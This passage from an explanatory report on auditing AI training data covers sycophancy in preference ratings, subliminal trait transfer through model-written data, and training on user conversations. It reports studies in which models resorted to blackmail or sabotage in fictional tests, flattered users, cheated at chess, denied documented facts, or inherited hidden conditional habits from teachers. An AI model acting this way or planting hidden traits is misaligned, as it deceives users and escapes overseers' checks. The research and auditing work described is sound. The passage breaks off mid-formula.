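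Some of the preference also passed to other models. Slanted Llama models answered 5,000 questions on general knowledge, language or school mathematics, none of them about opinions, and smaller student models trained on the answers. Students of teachers with opposite leanings differed in the same direction as their teachers, but their average gap on the covered questions was only 1.5 to 5.6 points, compared with 62.8 points between the teachers.

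### Why ordinary ratings may change little

Bhatia and colleagues tracked models' positions during training on popular public datasets. Example answers from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, made models more neutral. A small Llama model's probability of a neutral answer on immigration rose by 38 points, nearing its peak within the first tenth of training. Examples from Alpaca, a synthetic dataset, made the same model more supportive of immigration. These shifts match the datasets, where 72 percent of WildChat's sampled answers on contested topics were neutral and 67 percent of Alpaca's were supportive. The datasets' makers had only wanted to teach models to follow instructions.

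The team then trained the models on two standard preference datasets. Support on climate change rose by 20 points with one training method and by 27 with another, so the team's description of the changes in values as minimal is a little too strong. But most shifts were smaller, and the team found a likely reason. The chosen and rejected answers usually took similar positions and differed more in tone or length, so training on them mostly teaches style.

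To check this, the team had a model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts. When they used direct preference optimisation to favour the supportive answers, support on immigration rose by 53 points. When they favoured the opposing answers, the model moved only part of the way towards them. Another method, proximal policy optimisation, hardly changed the model in either direction, because it penalises moving away from the starting model. Liu and colleagues had switched off the equivalent penalty in their reinforcement learning.

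In both studies, example answers set a model's position, and preference optimisation strengthens a position more easily than it reverses one. Liu's preference data changed models more than the other study's did because every pair contained two opposing opinions. An auditor therefore needs to know how often the two answers in a pair disagree about values, because a dataset with few such pairs may have little effect on a model's politics, whoever rated it.

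Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* reports a similar pattern in much larger models. The team gave the base models of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash only supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the first step of post-training. On tests of refusals, ethical dilemmas and cheating, these models behaved much like the finished products. The tests don't cover political opinions, and the team warns against assuming that the result holds for other model families.

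### Do raters reward flattery?

Sycophancy means agreeing with or flattering a user when the case calls for correction or doubt. A common explanation is that people prefer answers that agree with them, and models learn this from their ratings. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation at Meta in *From Preference Data to Personalization*. To separate deserved agreement from flattery, they had a model judge whether each claim a user made was valid, then rate each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. For 92 percent of the 299 answers checked, the model matched the majority of three human judges on whether the agreement was inappropriate.

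The study covers three datasets. HH-RLHF, from Anthropic, contains choices by paid workers who imagined they had written the requests. Chatbot Arena contains votes by people comparing answers to their own questions, which makes it the closest of the three to a product's thumbs-up button. Community Alignment contains choices by people in five countries and is meant to record diverse values.

| Dataset | Preferred answer more agreeable | Equally agreeable | Less agreeable | Gap in points |
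|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | 10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | 8.6 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | 1.5 |

Much of the preference for agreement appeared where agreement was warranted. For valid factual claims, the gap was 14.5 points in HH-RLHF, 14.2 in Chatbot Arena and 4.1 in Community Alignment. When the researchers counted only inappropriate agreement, the gaps shrank to 2.3, 2.0 and 0.1 points.

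One result is less reassuring than these averages. When a user made an invalid claim about morals or another person, such as saying that a flatmate deserves to have her post thrown away because she is untidy, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable answer by 23.4 points. The gap was 3.4 points in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment, where voters slightly preferred the less agreeable answer. The study reports categories with more than 100 comparisons, and with 100 comparisons the margin of error would be roughly 14 points either way. The Chatbot Arena result would still be clear, but the other two could easily be chance.

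Even a weak preference for agreement may be harmful. Excluding ties, raters chose the more agreeable answer about 59 percent of the time in both HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and preference optimisation can magnify a majority of that size. Agreement is only one of many differences between answers, though, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues didn't train any models on these ratings. The evidence shows that raters don't always want flattery, but training could still turn their modest preference for agreement into a habit in the model.

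### Written instructions and user profiles

Bhattacharjee and colleagues also studied rubrics, the written instructions given to AI judges. They searched the catalogue of values from *Values in the Wild* for 20 that were likely to make a judge favour sycophancy, such as empathy and supportiveness. They then asked Claude Opus, without mentioning sycophancy, to write rubrics for these values. The rubric for social harmony rewarded answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong".

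For each value, the team trained one copy of a 3-billion-parameter Llama model on a rubric that emphasised it and another on a rubric that emphasised its opposite. After 1,000 steps of reinforcement learning, the first group agreed inappropriately in 39.88 percent of cases and the second in 36.93 percent, a gap of 2.95 points. With a neutral rubric, the rate was 37.89 percent, so emphasising the values added about 2 points. The effect is small, but all 20 pairs differed in the same direction, and the gap was still growing when training ended. It had been 0.34 points after 10 steps and 1.66 after 500.

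The team chose values because they were likely to cause trouble. With 20 randomly chosen values, the gaps went in both directions. The experiment therefore shows how a well-meant rubric can teach flattery, but it doesn't measure how often this happens. An auditor can check a rubric for the same fault by looking for phrases that would give a high score to an answer that leaves a false claim uncorrected.

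The largest effect in the study came from user profiles rather than training. Many assistants keep a profile of the user and add it to the conversation. Across 14 models, most of them now superseded, inappropriate agreement rose by 6.97 points when a one-paragraph profile of the user came directly before the question. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o mini. A profile of somebody else made little difference. The users were synthetic, so the numbers may be lower in real use.

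A user profile can change an assistant's answers without changing the model's parameters. An auditor who tests a model from a personal account with memory switched on could therefore attribute the profile's effects to the training data. To tell them apart, the auditor should ask the same questions once without a profile and once with one.

### Who rates, and what they are told

The contrast between Chatbot Arena and Community Alignment suggests that the choice of raters and their instructions matter, but it doesn't show which matters more. The datasets also differ in their questions and the answers offered. Language doesn't seem to explain the contrast, because the gap was only 0.7 points in the English part of Community Alignment. American raters in that dataset also preferred the less agreeable answer, by 14.2 points, when users made contested claims about themselves. They may have judged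 more critically because the task drew attention to values, while Chatbot Arena's voters just picked the answer they liked. Three of the study's authors helped create Community Alignment, which comes out best in the comparison, so a test by an outside group would be useful.

A cleaner test keeps the dataset and changes only whose ratings count. Sana, Wu and Wells (2026), in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, used PRISM, a public dataset that records its raters' backgrounds. They drew a panel of 145 raters by lottery, with quotas to match US adults on age, religion, education and four other attributes. They then trained Llama models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on either the panel's ratings or everyone's, and judged the results against 75 principles from a separate representative panel of Americans. The models trained on the panel's ratings ranked higher under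 all six ranking methods, and their advantage grew with model size. The rankings don't measure how large the difference would seem to a user, and the team used only one panel in its main experiments.

Sana and colleagues also corrected for how much each person had rated. In an ordinary dataset, someone who rates 200 pairs has 20 times the influence of someone who rates 10. Dividing each rating's weight by the number of ratings from that person gives both equal influence. Their second correction keeps everyone's ratings but gives more weight to people from underrepresented groups. It did better than using the raw data, though not as well as the panel.

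Demographic balance may matter less for some kinds of judgement. In *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (2026), 550 raters chose between two possible actions in a range of situations. Different demographic groups picked the action that showed a given trait at similar rates. This is compatible with the result from PRISM, since people can agree about everyday conduct and still disagree about politics or religion. Two groups can also have the same average while disagreeing about individual cases.

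Raters' working conditions might also affect their ratings. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) proposes that raters' mood and circumstances shift their choices in consistent ways, and that the model learns these shifts. Developers usually check a reward signal against set-aside ratings, but the check can't reveal the problem if the same tired or anxious people produced those ratings too. The paper offers a hypothesis and a way to test it, and the size of any effect is unknown.

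Replacing people with an AI judge changes the bias but doesn't remove it. According to earlier research summarised in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (2026), people are less sensitive to errors and favour answers that match their own stance, while advanced models put more weight on correctness and harmlessness.

Even ideal raters can only choose between the answers they are shown. Suppose the nephew whose uncle owes him wages gets two draft letters, one firm and one polite. A rater from a similar family may prefer the polite one, but the model can't learn from her choice that an older relative should speak to the uncle first. Recruiting more people like her won't fix this blind spot unless they can also write their own answers.

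### Auditing a preference dataset

An auditor with access to the ratings can take the following steps. The first two are still useful questions to ask the developer if the auditor doesn't have access.

1. **Find out who rated.** Ask for the number of raters, their countries and backgrounds, their pay and hours, and how many ratings each one gave. If ten people supplied half the ratings, the dataset mostly records the views of those ten.
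2. **Read the exact instructions.** Check whether raters judged answers to their own questions or imagined being the user, and whether they could choose "neither" or write a better answer. For an AI judge, get the full rubric and the name of the model.
3. **Sample by situation.** Take separate samples for cases such as valid facts, false claims, moral disputes and users' opinions of themselves. About 900 pairs per category give a margin of error of around 5 points, if 60 percent of the pairs differ on the quality in question.
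4. **Label the answers without knowing which one won.** Record each answer's position, how far it agrees with the user, its tone and its length. Have people who know the subject judge whether the user's claim is sound, and check a sample of any labels that come from a model.
5. **Measure the gap in values.** Count how often the two answers in a pair take different positions, and which position wins when they do. If 5 percent of the pairs differ and one side wins 90 percent of those, the dataset contains few opinions, but the ones it has are very lopsided.
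6. **Recount with different weights.** Give every rater an equal say, then weight the groups to match the people who will use the model. If the winning position changes, the developer's choice of raters has decided the matter.
7. **Have some of the pairs rated again.** Give the same pairs to similar raters with new instructions, and to new raters with the original instructions. Comparing both sets of results with the original ratings separates the effect of the instructions from the effect of the people.
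8. **Look for answers that nobody offered.** Take the checklist of situations used to find blind spots and see whether either answer in the relevant pairs mentions the missing norm. If neither does, the developer needs new answers, not more ratings.
9. **Train on the data and measure again.** Train copies of a small model on the original and the reweighted ratings, using the developer's own method and starting from the same point. Test them with the answer options in both orders and in free text.

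The last step is also necessary after a developer has cleaned a dataset. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that removing example answers with an unwanted trait often works surprisingly poorly. Even if a search finds no flattering answers left in the data, a model trained on it may still flatter people.

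## Checking what synthetic data passes on

Cleaning a dataset can fail because other models often write the example answers, and their text can pass on traits that nobody can find by reading it. Developers use model-written text in three main ways, and each can pass on values differently.

Language models can produce synthetic data by rewriting web pages. For Olmo 3, for example, GPT-4o mini turned Reddit threads into multiple-choice questions. The page supplies the facts, and the rewriting model selects and rewords them. Suppose a thread about unpaid wages in a family shop has ten replies about contracts and one that suggests asking an aunt to step in. A tidy rewrite will probably keep the advice about contracts and omit the suggestion to ask an aunt. An auditor can catch this by reading a few hundred pages alongside their rewrites and noting what was left out.

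Developers also use distillation, which trains a student model on a teacher model's answers. The student copies the teacher's positions, refusals and tone, and sometimes other traits. The slanted Llama models, for example, passed on a little of their politics through answers about school subjects. Finally, developers generate documents to teach a principle, such as the accounts of well-behaved AI that Tice and colleagues added to pretraining. Because the values in those documents are deliberate, an auditor has to check whether the model learned the intended value and kept it.

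### Owls in lists of numbers

In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning, in which a student model picks up a trait from data generated by a teacher model, even though the data never mentions the trait. For example, they told GPT-4.1 to prefer owls, had it produce lists of numbers, and fine-tuned another copy of GPT-4.1 on those numbers without the instruction. The student named its teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 percent of the time, according to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026). A student whose teacher had no favourite named the same animal or tree 12 percent of the time.

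The team also used a teacher that gave malicious answers. They removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666 and 911, but the student still became more likely to give harmful answers. In Scientific American's *Student AIs pick up unexpected traits from teachers through subliminal learning*, the policy researcher Merve Hickok suspects that the filtering missed some meaningful references. Cloud replies that even the model that wrote the numbers does no better than chance at picking out the ones linked to the trait.

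The effect appeared mainly when teacher and student were the same model. A simplified calculation shows why a shared starting point matters. Suppose a developer makes the teacher by fine-tuning a model, which changes its parameters by a small amount Δ, and the student starts from the original parameters. On any prompt, the two models' outputs differ by about *J*Δ, where *J* records how much each output changes when each parameter changes. One small training step of size η, taken to reduce the squared difference, moves the student's parameters by η*J*ᵀ*J*Δ. The overlap between that step and the teacher's own change is

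$$\Delta^{\top}\left(\eta J^{\top}J\Delta\right)=\eta\,\lVert J\Delta\rVert^2\ \ge\ 0$$

The overlap is never negative, whatever the prompt is about, so the first step of training on the teacher's numbers can't move the student away from the teacher's parameters. If the student starts from different parameters than the teacher did, their outputs no longer differ by *J*Δ and the calculation fails. Even when the calculation holds, it doesn't guarantee that the student will acquire the preference for owls, since the step may be too small or may not change the parameters that affect that preference.

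The owl teacher was given only an instruction, with no fine-tuning, so its case needs a further explanation. In *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction such as "You love cats" shifts a model's activations (the intermediate numbers it computes while processing text) in a nearly constant direction, and that a student trained on the resulting number lists learns a similar shift. Undoing the shift removed more than half of the trait from the student. For four of the 16 animals tested on one model, including raccoons and frogs, adding the shift directly never made the model name the animal, and students didn't learn those preferences from the numbers either. Shifts from OLMo, the family that includes Olmo 3, made lists from Qwen, a Chinese model, harder to predict, which is consistent with the effect's failure across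 model families.

### The training method matters

In *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026) trained student models on the same 25,800 number lists, generated by a teacher model that preferred cats. When training could change all the student's parameters, it named the cat as its favourite animal 3 percent of the time. It did so 87 percent of the time with the most restricted form of low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. The team reported each method at the learning rate that gave the strongest preference, so 87 percent is closer to a worst case than to a typical result.

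Blank and colleagues had found the effect only with low-rank training (LoRA). Feng and colleagues showed that full fine-tuning also transfers the preference strongly if the student is trained on 500,000 different lists, but not if it is trained on 10,000 lists repeated up to 40 times. They suggest that memorising lists becomes harder as the number of different lists grows, so training favours a simpler change that fits all of them and also produces the preference for cats. A company that adapts a model cheaply with LoRA may therefore pick up traits from a vendor's synthetic data that didn't appear in the vendor's own tests.

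The wording of the test question also affects what an audit finds. When Feng and colleagues asked student models for a favourite animal in one word, many answered "Qwen", but they mentioned the teacher's animal in everyday answers. *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that students often become more likely to name traits related to the teacher's, so an auditor should test for related traits as well.

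In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) tested traits more complex than a favourite animal. They trained a teacher model to answer in French whenever a prompt contained a woman's name, then trained a student on the teacher's number lists. The student answered in French on 23.5 percent of prompts with women's names from the teacher's training and on none with men's names. A student of a teacher that cheated at chess tried to cheat in 58.3 percent of games, compared with 10.9 percent for the original model. In both cases the student learned from the teacher's probabilities for the most likely next tokens, which carry more information than the chosen tokens alone. The students showed these habits more weakly than their teachers did, but the experiments show that a conditional habit can pass through numbers, and that an audit would have missed the French answers if none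 of its prompts contained a woman's name.

### A teacher that only scores

Some developers now use on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the text and the teacher supplies only the probability it would give each token. Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) tested whether this method passes on harmful habits in *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*. They fine-tuned teachers on bad advice or bad critiques about medicine or sport, then used them to train students on harmless prompts. The teachers made from an 8-billion-parameter Llama model gave harmful answers 83.3 percent of the time, compared with 6.7 percent for the original model.

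Students trained on the teachers' answers reached 57.6 percent, although a filter had removed answers that looked harmful. Students that wrote their own text reached 67.2 percent. When the team used mathematics problems instead of everyday prompts, the rates fell to 25.6 and 24.5 percent, despite more than six times as many examples. Mildly bad advice may have slipped through the filter on everyday prompts, which would explain part of the difference. In another test, the team had the student match the teacher's probabilities at each token of the correct answers that came with the mathematics problems. The average rate was still 21.8 percent, which bad advice can't explain because the text contained only sound mathematics.

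In a further test with another model, Askin and colleagues fixed the prompts and separately varied which model wrote the answers and which supplied the probabilities. The pattern of harm in the students followed the model that supplied the probabilities. An auditor should therefore ask which model supplied the probabilities as well as which one wrote the text. This influence can also help developers, because well-behaved teachers brought harmful students close to the original model's behaviour.

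### Traits that pass between model families

Using another company's model as teacher does not stop every trait from passing to the student. Even without a shared starting model, some traits pass through ordinary answers, which contain far more meaning than lists of numbers. Google DeepMind looked for the source of two faults in Gemini 3 Flash, which doubted that the year was really 2026 and resorted to blackmail in a contrived test. The team trained the base model on 10,000 prompts from Olmo 3's example conversations. Both faults appeared when the answers came from Gemini 3.1 Pro, a different model from the same company, but largely did not when the team used Olmo's original answers.

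The team then tried to remove the faults. For about 7 percent of the prompts, one of the two models' answers involved a date. Deleting those prompts had almost no effect on the doubts about the year, but replacing Gemini's answers to them with Olmo's removed the fault. The same happened with blackmail when the team deleted the 5 percent of prompts that involved role play or replaced the answers to them. After a deletion, the student may generalise from milder signs of the trait in the remaining answers, while replacement answers give it examples of different behaviour.

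*Open distillation of hereditary traits* (Conmy, 2026) reproduced much of this with open-weight models. Training an Nvidia model on answers from Google's Gemma 4 raised its blackmail rate from about 5 to 26 percent. Deleting the role-play prompts from the training data left the rate at 26 percent, but keeping them and replacing their answers with a better-behaved model's cut it to 8.7 percent. The same kind of training had no effect on a smaller Qwen base model.

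Conmy also used a Qwen teacher that actively denied about 44 percent of documented facts unfavourable to the Chinese government. A classifier flagged only four of 20,000 prompts and answers as sensitive. A small Llama model trained on the rest denied about 35 percent of the facts, up from 1 percent before training. Adding 660 questions about China with an honest model's answers lowered the rate to about 5 percent. Follow-up work suggests that more general political content may cause part of the effect, in which case a broader filter might have caught that content.

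These traits can also pass without the hidden signals in the owl experiment. Feng and colleagues describe similar transfers between model families, where people and models could often find faint traces of the teacher's preference in the filtered data. For example, a preference for Britain might show up as slightly more mentions of rain than expected.

### Documents about compassion for animals

Developers also use synthetic text to change a model's values on purpose. In *Alignment midtraining for animals*, Brazilek and Tidmarsh (2026) chose to target compassion for animals because ordinary safety training rarely covers it. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite to write about 3,000 documents in the style of institutional reports. The documents describe AI assistants as naturally developing empathy for non-human beings and present attention to welfare as leading to better results. A comparison set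 contained a similar number of questions with compassionate answers.

The team trained one copy of a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on each set and gave both a new test of 26 questions. The copy trained on documents scored 76.8 percent, and the copy trained on answers scored 40.4 percent. After further training on 2,500 ordinary example conversations with nothing about animals, the scores were 47.9 and 41.7 percent. After 5,000, they were 52.2 and 51.7 percent, and the difference was no longer significant.

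The model learned from every token of the documents but only from the short replies in the question set. It therefore trained on 5.12 million relevant tokens from the documents and 0.19 million from the replies, a 27-fold difference, so the large first gap doesn't show that documents teach values better than answers do. Brazilek and Tidmarsh acknowledge this and present the result as a comparison of two whole training methods. A fairer test would cut the documents to 0.19 million tokens or use 27 times as many answers.

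The score of the copy trained on answers rose from 40.4 to 51.7 percent during later training that had nothing to do with animals, so the test seems partly to measure how well a model answers questions. The model that wrote the documents also judged the test. When the team had other models write documents using identical templates, Gemini's documents produced a score of 46.7 percent, Claude Haiku 4.5's 38.4 and Grok-4-Fast's 37.3. The choice of model to write synthetic text may therefore matter a good deal, but the judge may also give higher scores to text that resembles its own, and each figure comes from a single training run.

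One result suggests that models learned more from the documents than phrases about animals. Although people never appear in the animal documents, models trained on them became more compassionate towards people than models trained on similar documents about urban density. This difference persisted after later training.

### Teaching the reasons

Anthropic has used synthetic text to fix a fault in its own models. Some Claude models resorted to blackmail or sabotage in fictional tests where an AI faced a threat to itself or its goals. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenes in which the assistant behaved well. This lowered the rate of bad behaviour only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on answers that also gave the assistant's ethical reasons lowered it to about 3 percent.

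The most efficient training set looked less like the test and consisted of conversations in which a user faces a dilemma and asks for advice, so the assistant has no power and nothing to lose. Three million tokens of these conversations did as well as 85 million tokens of scenes resembling the test. The model trained on advice also did best on the main measure of a broader automated audit. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on scenes close to the test, almost never resorted to blackmail but still misbehaved in unfamiliar situations much more often than later models.

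When Claude wrote the advice, a hidden instruction encouraged it to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how the model should behave. Claude then rewrote each answer to fit the constitution better. Without the rewriting step, the rate of bad behaviour was 19 percent instead of about 1 percent. The developer left the instruction out of the training data, so someone reading the finished conversations can't tell how much the instruction contributed.

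Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and on stories of admirable AIs, which cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. The benefit survived reinforcement learning, but that training targeted harmlessness, so it pushed in the same direction as the documents. Brazilek and Tidmarsh found that most of their effect disappeared after unrelated training. The evidence that the benefit lasts would be stronger if it survived months of training on office work and code.

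Jack Lindsey of Anthropic is less hopeful in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). He writes that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. *Teaching Claude Why* is compatible with this view, since it includes a clear case of narrow learning alongside its successes. OpenAI's trial of documents about AI, which made no consistent difference in ordinary chats, also supports Lindsey's caution. An auditor should test the model in situations that the synthetic text never described, and shouldn't accept a developer's description of the principles it taught as evidence that the model applies them.

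### Rare text and repeated answers

Synthetic data can also reduce variety. Suppose one document in 100,000 mentions a certain mourning custom, and a model writes 100,000 documents to train its successor. Even if the model reproduces every frequency perfectly, the chance that no document mentions the custom is (1 − 0.00001)¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰, or about 37 percent. In that case, a successor trained only on those documents cannot learn about the custom. *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data* (Shumailov et al., 2024) calls this process model collapse. It describes experiments that trained each generation of a model on the previous one's output and found that rare content disappears first.

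Keeping human text in the mixture prevents much of the loss. If a share *p* of human documents mentions the custom, and each model writes about it only a fraction *c* as often as its training text does, then

$$q_{t+1}=c\,\left[h\,p+(1-h)\,q_t\right]$$

where *q_t* is the custom's share in generation *t*'s output and *h* is the share of human text in each mixture. With *c* = 0.8 and no human text, the custom falls to 11 percent of its original frequency after ten generations. If half of each mixture is human text, it settles at about 67 percent. Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) make a related argument in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, where errors stay bounded if developers add synthetic data to the original data instead of replacing it.

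This reply depends on which human text the developer keeps. A quality filter that selects for long explanations may remove the few posts that mention the custom, which would make *p* in the formula zero. Adding more of the remaining text wouldn't change that.

Variety can also shrink across models. In *Artificial Hivemind* (2025), Jiang, Chai and colleagues found that different models give strikingly similar answers to open-ended questions. When asked for a metaphor about time, most described time as a river or a weaver. Shared teacher models, similar web text and similar rewards could all contribute, and the answers alone don't show which causes are responsible.

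An auditor can measure the same thing for advice. The chance that one answer from each of two models makes the same recommendation is Σ *a_k b_k*, where *a_k* and *b_k* are the two models' shares for recommendation *k*. Suppose one model tells the nephew to send a firm letter 80 percent of the time, a polite letter 15 percent and to send an older relative 5 percent, and a second model splits 70, 25 and 5. A user who asks the second model for another opinion would get the same recommendation 60 percent of the time. Two mediators from a group that splits 40, 30 and 30 would agree 34 percent of the time.

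### What reading the data can catch

Reading the data is still the easiest check, and it finds many problems. Readers can spot a teacher's stated opinions, its habits of refusal, invented facts, and, if they have the original, whatever a rewrite left out. Reading works less well on mild traits spread over thousands of answers. Conmy combined several passes of a filter for negative emotion, which together removed about twice as many answers as a single pass, but the student's score on a ten-point scale fell only from 0.68 to 0.63.

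Readers can't detect some influences in the data, such as those in the number lists and the correct mathematics answers. Feng and colleagues also describe a method that generates no new text. A model told to love owls scores the pairs in an existing preference dataset, and the developer keeps the pairs for which that instruction most shifts the model towards the chosen answer. A student trained on this selection can come to prefer owls, even if people wrote every word of it. An auditor should therefore treat a model that selects data as a possible source of values.

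*Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes a way to identify inherited traits from the changes in a student model's parameters, without access to the training data. Most outsiders don't have the parameters of commercial models, so they can only test the models' behaviour and ask where the data came from.

### A provenance checklist

For each synthetic source, an auditor should ask the developer five questions.

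1. Which teacher wrote, rewrote, selected or scored the text? Get the exact version, any instructions that the developer removed before training, and whether the teacher and student share a base model. Give the teacher the same value tests as the student. The student may be worse, as Google DeepMind found for blackmail.
2. Which prompts did the teacher answer? Ask who wrote them and which situations they leave out. Check small groups such as role play separately, because 5 percent of the prompts can determine a trait.
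3. Which filter did the developer use? Get the rule and the number of items it removed, and read a sample of them. Ask whether the developer deleted bad answers or replaced them with another model's.
4. What share of each training stage was synthetic? Ask for tokens as well as documents, the number of distinct items, and how much human text stayed in the mixture. A count of documents alone would have hidden the 27-fold difference in the animal experiment.
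5. What comparison run did the developer make? The most useful one keeps the prompts, the number of tokens and the training method, and changes only the teacher. If the trait disappears, the teacher's answers are the likely cause. If it stays, look at the prompts or the base model.

An auditor who can get the prompts can run a small comparison without the developer's help. In one of Conmy's experiments, generating 20,000 answers cost about $3, and training a student model on them cost about $30. Finding no problem at that scale doesn't show that a larger model has none, especially if the developer uses a different training method.

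## Training on user conversations and how it goes wrong

A developer with a popular product can train on its own users' conversations, which no vendor can sell it. These conversations contain what people really ask, in their own words, and often how they reacted to the answers. But this feedback comes from the same people the model is talking to, so a model can get better ratings by changing how users feel about an answer as well as by improving the answer. A user may have just told the model that he is lonely, whereas the model has no information about a paid rater, who usually compares two answers and moves on.

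### From one chat to the next model

Suppose the nephew whose uncle owes him two months' wages likes the firm letter the assistant wrote for him and presses the thumbs-up button. The product logs the chat, the rating and whatever he does next, such as asking for a shorter version. The developer then checks his account settings to see whether it may train on the chat.

If a company is allowed to train on its users' conversations, it cleans them first. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe how Meta cleans conversations with the AI characters that people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. The team filters the conversations for privacy and safety, then removes prompts that closely resemble others. It adjusts the remaining data so that no character supplies more than 3 percent of the conversations and at least 10 percent of the samples are opening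 exchanges. Each of these rules changes whose habits the next model learns from.

The developer then turns reactions into training material. It can train a second model to predict a thumbs-up and use the prediction as a reward signal, or it can turn a complaint into a preference pair. The developer tests the retrained model on fixed sets of questions and usually runs an A/B test, giving the new model to randomly chosen users and comparing their reactions with everyone else's. If the results look good, all users get the new model, and their conversations with it go into the next log. Nie and colleagues developed 15 generations of their model this way, the last eight of them after its public launch.

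The log doesn't record what happened when the uncle read the letter. If he took it as an insult, the nephew probably won't change his rating, so the letter stays in the data as a success, and training can then reward an answer that came from a blind spot.

### Whose conversations get in

*User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) analysed 28 privacy policies, notices and help pages from six American developers: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The researchers concluded that all six appeared to train on consumers' chats by default. The evidence is weakest for Amazon, whose written policies don't mention AI training, so the researchers relied on a notice in Amazon's chatbot. Most of the policies dated from May 2025.

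The defaults were much the same in late 2026. Begeek's *Données personnelles* (2026), a French guide to privacy settings published in September, lists ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot and Grok as training on conversations by default, while Meta's rules vary by country. Barrett (2026), in *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, also reports that most major chatbots train on conversations by default. ChatGPT's default applies to Plus and Pro subscribers as well as free users, according to OpenAI's *What if I want to keep my history on*.

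The same consent rule can be described as a choice or as an opt-out. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* presents training on chats as a choice, which existing users had to make by October 2025 to keep using Claude. *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage* (Wheeler, 2025) describes the same change as a move from opt-in to opt-out, because the new terms allow training unless the user disables it. An auditor should therefore check what happens to the chats of users who never change their settings.

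Coding assistants collect more than chat. On 24 April 2026, GitHub, a Microsoft-owned platform for sharing code, began training on how people on its Free, Pro and Pro+ plans use its coding assistant, unless they opted out. The data can include file names, the code around the cursor and whether the programmer accepted or changed a suggestion. GitHub had previously trained on interactions from Microsoft's own employees and reported that users then accepted more suggestions, so programmers at one large company influenced the tool's suggestions early on.

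Opting out also doesn't always keep conversations out of training. If a ChatGPT user who has opted out rates an answer, the whole conversation may still be used for training, according to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*. Similarly, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, feedback from a user who has switched off the relevant setting can add the last 24 hours of that user's chats to the training data. People who opt out may therefore enter the data only through conversations they felt strongly enough to rate.

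Business customers are probably the largest missing group. King and colleagues found that developers typically exclude them from training, and the current terms of OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub still exclude them by default. If a nurse asks about an illness through a hospital's business account, the conversation isn't used for training, while a patient's conversation about the same illness on a free account may be. The model could get a lot of feedback on how to reassure patients and very little from people who would notice a wrong dose.

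Children's chats are missing from some logs but not others. In 2025, Anthropic accepted no users under 18, Microsoft excluded signed-in minors from training, and Google asked teenagers to opt in. King and colleagues thought Amazon, Meta and OpenAI probably trained on teenagers' chats by default. GitHub's change excludes students and teachers who get the Pro plan free, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*. Temporary chats in ChatGPT and Gemini are also excluded from training.

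Opting out can also shift the balance of tastes in the training data, just as withdrawn articles do in a news corpus. Suppose half of a chatbot's users prefer frank answers and half prefer praise. If 30 percent of the first group and 10 percent of the second opt out, the users who prefer praise supply 56 percent of the remaining conversations (0.9/1.6).

Even if every user took part, the feedback would still leave out the people users ask about, such as their uncles, flatmates and former husbands. When a user asks about a quarrel, the feedback nearly always comes from only one side of it.

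### Turning reactions into a reward

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, built a reward from the heart emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to an answer. They chose it partly because people who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be using the chatbot in their second week. This choice already favoured answers that bring people back.

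Only about 0.1 percent of answers get a heart. The team collected a million examples from live traffic, raised the share with hearts to 10 percent, and trained a small Llama model to estimate the probability that an answer would get one. They then used that estimate as a reward, alongside separate rewards for helpfulness and safety.

The reward reflected the habits of the few users who react. Hearts were most common in conversations about bonding with the AI, recommendations and personal writing, and often marked a warm goodbye. Users seldom like refusals, so the reward sometimes gave low scores to correct ones. Filtering the data for safety hardly reduced this bias, and the team relied on the separate safety reward to counteract it.

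Written replies contain more information than an emoji. Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, had GPT-4o classify users' messages in WildChat, a collection of real ChatGPT conversations. Of these messages, 26.5 percent were further attempts that included a correction, clarification or other feedback, while only 1.25 percent expressed praise or satisfaction. The team's method has a model revise its earlier answer in line with the user's comment, then treats the revision as the better answer in a preference pair. It discards the pair, and with it the user's correction, if a reward model scores the revision below the original.

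Filtering user feedback can remove feedback the model needs. In *Improve Large Language Model Systems with User Logs*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2026) convert complaints into short rules, such as using less technical language, then have the model predict the rules for the same request without seeing the complaint. A close match suggests that the feedback is sound. A poor match may mean that the feedback contains information the model lacks, or that it is noise or personal bias, and the model can't distinguish between these cases.

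Bayes' rule shows the problem. If α is the share of sound feedback and *g* is how far the feedback lies from the model's prediction, then

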